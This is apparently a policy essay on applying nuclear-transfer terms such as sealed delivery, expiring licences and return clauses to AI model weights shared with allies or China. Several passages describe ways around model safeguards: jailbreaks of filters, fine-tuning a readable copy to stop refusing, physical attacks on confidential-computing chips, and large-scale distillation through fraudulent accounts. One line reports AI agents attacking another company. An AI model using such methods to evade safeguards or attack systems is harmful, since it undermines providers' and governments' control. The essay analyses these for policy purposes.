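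Both proposals would give allies an explicit exchange of benefits for restraint, which they now lack. But the Quebec Agreement is an awkward model because it was secret and did not bind Congress. A secret arrangement on AI between a president and an ally's leader would be just as fragile, and it would also have to bind private companies, which Roosevelt did not need to worry about.

Atoms for Peace has a different problem, which is that civilian help could also support weapons work. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. O'Keefe's plan would face less of this risk if members gave each other access to AI through their own servers, since the provider could refuse dangerous requests and keep the weights. If members shared chips or weights, a recipient could later use them for other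 purposes.

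## Applying the treaty terms to AI model weights

The nuclear agreements relied mainly on six kinds of terms: sealed delivery, limits on purpose, consent for onward transfer, rules on derived knowledge, continuing supply, and return or destruction. A company or government could write any of them into a contract for an AI model, but they may not work because weights are easy to copy.

### Copying a trillion numbers

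A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, so it fits on an ordinary drive. Each byte has eight bits, so the file contains 8,000 billion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits (10 gigabits) a second could send it in 800 seconds, which is just over 13 minutes at full speed, or about 14 with normal overheads.

Model weights can be copied in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. Iran, by contrast, could not readily build new F-14s and spent decades stripping parts from some to keep others flying. Theft is also harder to detect with weights than with uranium. Inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

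The size of a model's weights offers some protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that a thief would struggle to send it out unnoticed. A data centre can make this harder by limiting its outgoing traffic. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to send.

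But the centre also has to send answers to its users. If it sent 400 characters a second to each of 10,000 simultaneous users, it would need 32 megabits a second, enough to copy the whole model out in about three days. A traffic limit therefore works better for a model that serves a few hundred officials than for one that serves a whole country. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes protecting models against the most advanced states with special buildings whose links carry data in only one direction.

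### Delivering weights under seal

Australia is to receive its submarine reactors welded shut, so that it can run the submarines without handling the fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is confidential computing. A computer normally must decrypt a file to use it, which exposes the contents to whoever controls the machine. In confidential computing, as Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the chips decrypt and process the data in a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read.

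NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide from the leading maker of AI chips, describes how a provider could deliver a model this way. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and decides which chips, software and settings it will accept.
2. The recipient gets the encrypted file. It can copy the file freely, but the copies are useless without the key.
3. The recipient starts the provider's approved software in the protected area of its machine.
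4. A checking service sends the machine a new random number. The machine returns a signed report that includes this number and identifies its chips, software and settings.
5. The service compares the report with the provider's list and rejects anything unexpected. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights, and the model starts to answer questions.

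The signature in the fourth step is hard to forge because NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each chip at the factory. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying the licence to a single machine in a similar way, so that neither the encrypted weights nor the licence would work anywhere else.

A provider could also make the licence expire. After 90 days, for example, the approved software would erase the key, and the machine would have to pass the check again to get another. The software would need a clock that the recipient could not turn back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a possible component, system software that securely records how long it has been running.

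The location of the keys also affects how quickly a provider can stop the model. In NVIDIA's design, the key server is in the customer's own building, so the provider could not stop the model just by cutting the connection and would have to wait for the licence to run out. A provider that wanted to stop it faster would keep the key server at home.

### How strong the seal is

The technology is already on sale. NVIDIA first shipped an AI chip with this protection in July 2023, according to Jang. The company claims that its newer chips run at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on, and that the protection works across as many as eight linked chips. Besides Google, companies using the protection include Dell and SpaceXAI, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Jang found no equivalent protection on the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, so a provider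 would have to limit delivery to hardware that has it.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that they could cheaply defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA with physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to stop physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that such protections were supposed to withstand exactly this threat. His objection matters especially for a foreign transfer, because the recipient would own the building and could work on the machines for months.

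Other researchers have found smaller gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic review of NVIDIA's system, calls it a major step forward but concludes that it does not always protect the information surrounding the main data. The reviewers also found the system's proprietary parts hard to check. At present, the seal would probably stop an administrator who tried to copy a model over the network, but a provider should not rely on it against a government that has decided to open the machines.

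A broken seal would also harm the provider more than it would with a reactor, because somebody who extracted the weights from one machine could make any number of copies, while somebody who cut open one reactor would get the fuel inside it. Radiation makes a used reactor dangerous to open. Chips have no similar protection, and attackers have more time to study them as they age.

Engineers have suggested stronger ways to seal the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes building them permanently into a chip's circuits, so that there is no separate file to copy, but the recipient would need new chips to run a newer model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes altering some of the weights so that the model gives almost random answers to anyone without a secret key. This could protect the file even after it left the approved machine, though a thief who broke into the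 machine while the model was running might also find the key.

### Limits on purpose

The 1958 agreement lets Britain use American secrets for plans that serve the two countries' "mutual interests", a phrase the agreement does not define. AI providers have better ways to enforce such a limit. They can train a model to refuse some requests. If the model runs on their own servers, they can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

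With sealed delivery, as in NVIDIA's design, the provider sees neither the customer's questions nor the model's answers, which is a large part of the attraction for a foreign defence ministry. But the provider still chooses the approved software. If that software includes filters that block certain requests, a recipient that removes them will fail the check and won't get the decryption key. The check therefore partly enforces the recipient's promise about how it will use the model. By contrast, a recipient with a readable copy of the weights could train the model to stop refusing requests.

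Filters can fail, as the dispute over jailbreaks of Fable 5 suggested, and deciding what they should block would be difficult because a model that finds weaknesses in an ally's own networks can find the same weaknesses in a neighbour's. The two sides might agree to have the software count suspicious requests and report only the total, much as an information barrier reveals only whether a warhead passes a test. The recipient would need to trust that the software reported nothing else.

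### Fine-tuned copies and distillation

Britain needed American consent to offer Canada submarines with British-built reactors, because the technology derived from an American reactor. AI developers can also derive one model from another, either by changing the original's weights or by training a new model on its answers.

A recipient with a readable copy of a model's weights can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on its own data. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* estimates that a minor update alters 2 to 5% of the weights. After such an update, a trillion-parameter model would still share at least 950 billion weights with the original, so anyone who could compare the two files would have little trouble proving where the new one came from. The AUKUS rule, which extends restrictions to whatever a recipient derives from the supplier's information, would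 suit this case well. But the modified file would be hard to obtain if the recipient ran it privately.

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without requiring access to its weights. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, so comparing the files would prove very little. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

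AI developers object when a competitor distills their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach.

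Three American security agencies made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused, and alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, the model that the US government had briefly kept from foreigners in June. Anthropic reported that it had stopped further attempts by seven Chinese laboratories since February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

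The agencies named companies and models but did not publish the underlying records, and at least one detail looks wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The American companies also have a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper rivals. Even so, several organisations have made accusations and described similar methods, so distillation probably took place on a large scale. It is less clear how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

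According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) provides some support for the claim about American companies, repeating a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. But even if the technique is common, that would not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

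These Chinese companies had made no promises to the American government. A treaty ally would have made such promises, but it could still let a model's abilities leak. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had with the models through legitimate accounts. An allied contractor could sell such records without accessing the weights, and each answer in them might be harmless by itself.

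A treaty could ban the use of the model's outputs to train other models, and limit how many outputs the recipient stores in one place. It could not sensibly ban all sharing of outputs, because allies want AI to produce reports, translations and computer code that they can share. The ally's government would have to enforce the training ban on its own companies, which might be hard if a model trained on the outputs showed no obvious sign of it.

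American agencies advise providers to look for distillation by watching for accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum use as soon as they open, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also recommend secretly switching suspected accounts to a weaker model. That would be awkward between allies, because an honest customer could never be sure it was getting the model it had paid for. The Polaris agreement required the United States to make Britain's missiles to the same standards as its own, and an ally buying AI might want a similar guarantee.

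### Advice on training methods

Much of a model's quality comes from knowing how to train it, and an expert can pass this knowledge on through the kind of negative guidance that American officials planned for France. Telling a foreign developer that a new training method stops working in large models could keep the developer from spending months testing it on thousands of chips.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that these insights are much harder to contain than weights. They exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the paper thought even weak adversaries could exploit such human failings.

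The report also gives some idea of what training knowledge is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would have needed about 2.8 times as much computing power to get the same result. That figure combines the effects of many ideas, and one conversation would usually reveal only a few of them.

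Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb designers it sent to Beijing. To protect the most valuable ideas, a company might also have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. This would be a greater change for AI companies than it was for weapons laboratories, because AI researchers often change employers, publish some of their work, and generally work under no equivalent of the Restricted Data rules.

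Even testing by an ally can involve advice. When British testers tell an American company how they got round a model's safeguards, the company's engineers may explain how they trained the model to help find the fault. An agreement on testing could require both sides to record these discussions and decide in advance which subjects to avoid. A provider that hands over readable weights gives up some of this protection anyway, since experts can study them to learn about its training methods.

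### Dependence and the length of a licence

Supply limits gave providers their most lasting influence in the earlier cases, though some limits took effect much faster than others. With AI, the speed also varies widely, depending on how the ally receives the model.

| What the ally has | If the provider stops supplying it | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the company's servers | It loses the model at once | The American intelligence reports that Britain reportedly lost in 1973 |
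| A sealed copy with an expiring licence | It can use the model until the licence runs out | Britain's Trident missiles between services |
| A readable copy of the weights | It keeps the model but gets no newer ones | China's enrichment plant after the Soviets left |

Unlike a fighter aircraft, a model does not wear out, and it becomes less useful only because newer models are better. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters might be satisfied with the same model for years, but a team defending a power grid could become vulnerable within months if attackers had a better one. Any recipient that runs its own copy will also eventually need to replace its chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports too.

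With a sealed copy, the length of the licence largely determines how dependent the ally is. A 30-day licence would leave it almost as exposed as a customer using the company's servers. A two-year licence would give it time to find another supplier, but the provider would have to wait up to two years for a cut-off to take full effect. The two sides could also require the provider to give notice before refusing to renew, just as the 1958 agreement requires a year's notice to end the exchange of information.

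Many governments already worry that American companies could switch off their technology. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American AI export programme use confidential computing to reassure them. This would address a related fear, that the provider might read their data, but an ally would still lose access if its licence expired and was not renewed. It would therefore need a firm commitment to renewal as well as good encryption.

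The provider can become dependent too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that large data centres are expensive to move, so a country that hosts many of them could use them as leverage in a dispute. Its laws might also allow it to demand data from the companies operating there. The provider also cannot guarantee the data centres' safety. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

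### Return or destruction

AUKUS lets Britain and the United States demand their equipment back after a serious breach. But asking an ally to return model weights would be pointless, because the ally could have kept a copy.

Destroying the key would be more effective. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* makes the model provider responsible for retiring old keys. If the recipient had only the encrypted file, it would be left with a terabyte of data it couldn't use, whether or not it cooperated. But if the key server were in the recipient's building, the provider might have to wait for the licence to expire. A provider could recover control of a sealed model more easily than of anything in the nuclear agreements, except perhaps unused material.

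All this works only if the seal has held. If somebody had already extracted the weights, destroying the key would have no effect on that copy, and inspectors could not search every drive in a country for it. Any student models trained on the original's answers would also survive. The lost copy would become less valuable as better models appeared, but it might still help a recipient that had nothing as good, just as the obsolete Soviet R-2 missiles helped China.

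### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Nuclear agreements may not be the right model for AI. Private companies sell the same general-purpose models to hospitals, banks and armies, so strict terms would affect far more people than the rules on submarine reactors did. Researchers around the world also publish how to improve AI, whereas governments kept most nuclear weapons research secret.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not stop it permanently. He thinks governments will eventually need to focus less on models than on whatever makes them a source of harm. If he is right, an agreement on weights would be useful mainly because it gave governments time to prepare.

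The argument for the comparison is that it concerns the terms of a transfer rather than the technology. Engineers who learn that a design will fail keep that knowledge, whether they work on missiles or AI models. Iran's F-14s, though not nuclear weapons, needed spare parts for the same reason that British missiles need servicing. Companies have also adopted similar terms for purely commercial reasons. NVIDIA describes the check on a customer's machine as the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable".

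That defence is stronger for some terms than for others. Encryption works equally well whether or not the recipient could get another model. Rules on derived knowledge are harder to apply, because so much AI research is public that a recipient can plausibly claim to have had the same idea independently. The objection is strongest against supply limits, because an ally that loses access to an American model may find a Chinese one nearly as good within days. Threatening to withhold a model is therefore likely to work only while the model is clearly better than the alternatives at something the ally needs.

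## Whether a rival state could be given AI on these terms

The Atomic Energy Act lets the United States share nuclear weapon designs only with a country that has made substantial progress on its own weapons and is contributing to a common defence. No law sets similar conditions for AI. If one did, many American allies would fail the progress condition. China would probably meet it, but would fail the common defence condition because it is not an American ally.

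### How far behind China is

In 1958 Congress's atomic energy committee expected a qualified country to have its own laboratories, factories and test site. The rough equivalents for AI are skilled research teams, the chips and data centres needed to train large models, and a record of training good ones. China has several companies with such a record, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Among American allies, France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but their models trail the leaders. Many of Google's best AI researchers are in Britain, but they work for an American company. Most other allies have less than these three countries.

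Estimates of China's lag differ because they measure different things. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match American scores on an index that combines many tests. Because the figure is an average, the gap today could be wider or narrower. The figure also leaves out unreleased models and cannot separate a developer's own progress from abilities gained by distilling American models.

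The gap in chips is larger. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, but the chips on the market give some support for his claim. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese chips still cannot match some capabilities of Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024. Chinese developers may also depend on newer American chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

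A strict committee might therefore hesitate over China's factories, as it could have hesitated over France's lack of an enrichment plant in 1960, but it could hardly deny that China has made substantial progress. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

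China is already an AI power, but American help could still shorten the American lead, which is what Washington most wants to keep. The alliance condition would rule out such help, as it did for the Soviet Union. The case for an exception is strongest where both countries would be safer if the rival had the technology. Congress made such an exception in 1994, when it allowed the sharing of some secret nuclear data for verification.

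Export law is much more flexible than the Atomic Energy Act. It lets the Commerce Department license sales to a rival without finding that the buyer contributes to American defence. When the department eased its policy on selling advanced chips to China in January 2026, the change took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment. By contrast, a military nuclear agreement with Britain would have to be before Congress for sixty days before it could take effect.

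### Which terms would bind a rival

The terms of the nuclear agreements look similar on paper, but they depend on different things to enforce them.

| Term | What enforces it | How a rival might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose, onward transfer and derived knowledge | The recipient's government | Break them in secret |
| Security standards and inspections | The recipient's staff, and access for inspectors | Hide a second site, or expel the inspectors |
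| Renewed licences, updates and spare parts | The recipient's need for more | Build up stocks, buy elsewhere or make its own |
| Encrypted weights in a sealed machine | The hardware | Open the machine in a state laboratory |
| Use over a network | The provider, which keeps the model | Collect the answers and train another model on them |

A rival will sometimes keep a promise out of self-interest. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists or criminals to have a model that can attack power grids, so each could expect the other to be fairly serious about a ban on giving them one. In May 2026 Bessent gave this as a purpose of talks with China, saying the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). A Chinese promise not to let the armed forces study an American model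 would be much less believable, because breaking it would help China and be hard to detect.

Supply limits work on allies partly because allies are willing to remain dependent. Britain has relied on American missiles for decades, but China set out to replace Soviet help as soon as that help ended. A rival that expects to be cut off will start looking for a substitute before the first delivery, or refuse it.

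Physical limits rely least on goodwill, but a rival state would be the most capable attacker. If researchers could cheaply defeat the protections on current AI chips, a government with hundreds of engineers probably could too. Keeping the model on American servers would prevent this, but China's government would be reluctant to send its questions to a machine that American intelligence agencies might be able to read.

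### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the terms hold. Suppose they hold with probability *q*. If they do, the provider gains *G*, perhaps a lower risk of an accidental war. If they fail, it gains nothing and loses *L*, perhaps because the rival copies the model and uses it in cyberattacks. The transfer is worth making on average if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or in other words if

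*G* ÷ *L* > (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

At *q* = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05, so the gain needs to be only about a twentieth of the loss. At *q* = 0.5, it is 1, so the gain must exceed the loss. At *q* = 0.2, it is 4, so the gain must be more than four times the loss. A provider might use 0.95 for a close ally and 0.5 or 0.2 for a rival, but nobody has measured any of these values.

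The test becomes harder to pass the longer the terms must last. If they have a 95% chance of surviving each year, they have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten years. For a transfer that benefits the provider only if the terms last that long, the gain would have to be at least two-thirds of the loss. Some benefits would arrive even if the terms later failed, which makes the test easier. If the provider were certain to receive the whole gain, the gain would have to exceed only (1 − *q*) times the loss, or half the loss at *q* = 0.5.

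*q* and *L* are connected, although the calculation treats them as separate. The more valuable the sealed model, the more a rival will spend on breaking the seal, so the transfers that would do the most damage if the seal broke are also the most likely to fail. The formula also assumes that refusing has no downside and that the rival would never get the ability otherwise. If China would develop a similar model seven months later anyway, the United States would lose only a seven-month lead from a leak. The formula also leaves out the reaction of allies, who might object to a rival getting something they could not, and the chance that a catastrophic loss would be too serious to average with other outcomes.

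### Conditional chip sales to China

The United States has already tried allowing sales of AI technology to China under conditions, though the sales were of chips rather than models. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, effectively stopping sales, but reversed course in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from the chip. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to ask whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

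On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and announced that China could buy the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The US government collected the fee as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States on their way to China.

The Commerce Department set out the other terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Sales of any chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the seller had to show that the sales would not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep banned users from renting the chips remotely, and existing restrictions on military use still applied. The buyer would need a new licence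 to pass the chips to another company in China, and the department would normally refuse it.

The strongest of these terms apply before the chips leave the United States, when American officials can count and test them. After delivery, the US government relies mainly on the Chinese buyer to keep out forbidden users. None of the terms lets Washington disable a chip in a Chinese data centre. A remote off switch would make the terms easier to enforce, but the dispute over the H20 suggests that China would refuse to buy any chip it suspected of having one.

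Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing held back approval for large imports because it did not want to become more dependent on American technology. In November 2026, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to CNA's version of the report, Chinese officials had earlier told companies they could buy limited numbers to train models, but wanted them to run the models on Chinese chips.

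Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales had included all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of its real price. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stockpile in other quarters, it had not yet counted most of it as sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

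Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had complained as early as January that China was rejecting the H200, according to a headline noted in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

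Beijing acted much as one would expect of a rival that recognised a supply limit. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But the government evidently thought protecting its own chip industry was worth slower progress in the meantime. It did not reject all American hardware, since Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card. China may also have been using the delay to bargain for better chips.

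The changing terms of American policy gave China another reason for caution. The rule of 16 November on remote use now requires data centres anywhere to get a licence before supplying a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s provide. It also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts serving such a customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

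### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and established a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the dialogue as a place to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and do not mention sharing technology.

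The warning channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. That has become a practical concern since OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

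In a November speech, Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This is the closest the dialogue has come to a transfer of knowledge. A general testing method would probably be safe to share, but comments on a particular Chinese model would be riskier because they could amount to negative guidance.

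After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one interview he applied this to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower commitment in 2024, that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

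China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but disagreements within the American government had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

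### The case for a narrow transfer

Verification tools are the easiest transfer to defend. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared kinds of safety research by how far cooperation might spread dangerous abilities or expose secrets. They found that verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation. For example, a device could confirm that a data centre was not training a model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the model. China would learn how the device worked, but this would not help it train a better model. The United States would get information about China that it could not easily get otherwise.

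If American and Chinese engineers designed the device together and published the design, neither government would have to trust a machine that only the other understood. This would avoid the suspicion that surrounded the H20. However, engineers who know how a detector works may find ways to deceive it.

The two countries could also share a computer that neither controlled alone. They might put it in a neutral country, guard it together and split the key so that the computer ran only when both agreed. After a suspected AI attack, each side could load its secret records, and the computer could report only whether the two sets of records pointed to the same source. Neither country would have to give the other its records or a leading model. Each would still need to be sure that the other's guards and engineers had not tampered with the computer.

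A sealed model for one defined use would be a more ambitious transfer. The provider could choose an older model, limit it to a task such as finding new medicines, and cap the number of answers it gave. If the seal failed, the loss would be small because China's own models would already be almost as good. Trump's suggestion about Blackwell chips follows similar reasoning, as did the Soviet decision to give China the obsolete R-2 missile.

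Supporters of selling chips to China make a broader argument that the sales benefit the United States. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Nvidia stood to earn billions from the sales. The argument also depends on China continuing to buy, which Beijing's response to the H200 makes doubtful.

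Before the dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested sharing experience of managing AI's effects on society and leaving disputes over chips to other meetings. Small projects would then have a better chance of surviving the next round of export controls.

### The case against

McGuire argues that competition leaves little room for cooperation. A country that believes it can catch up has little reason to accept limits in exchange for help, and the country in front has little reason to help it. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees value in talking, which could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

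Bessent takes a firmer position, saying that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected even to selling chips to China, and in January 2026 compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, since China already has capable models and chips of its own. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers. But his concern applies more strongly to a leading model, because China could use a stolen copy immediately, whereas it would need months to train a similar model on the chips.

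Even if the seal stayed unbroken, a Chinese laboratory could distill the model by training its own model on the answers, and the American company could not see whether it was doing so. The company could limit the number of answers, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation might make the model useless for serious research.

It is also hard to choose which model to send. A model no better than China's own would be fairly safe to send, but China would have little reason to accept an American machine with restrictions when it could run its own model without them. A much better model would tempt China to accept the restrictions and then break them. There may be a useful middle ground in specialised fields where American models are ahead but have little military value, such as some kinds of medical research. Even there, China would have to believe that the sealed machine was not sending information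 back to the United States.

These objections are persuasive against giving China the weights of a leading model, even under seal. They are much weaker against sharing verification tools, because China could keep or copy a detector without gaining a more powerful AI. Deception is the greater danger with such tools, since a government that trusted a faulty detector might relax its own precautions while its rival trained a forbidden model elsewhere.
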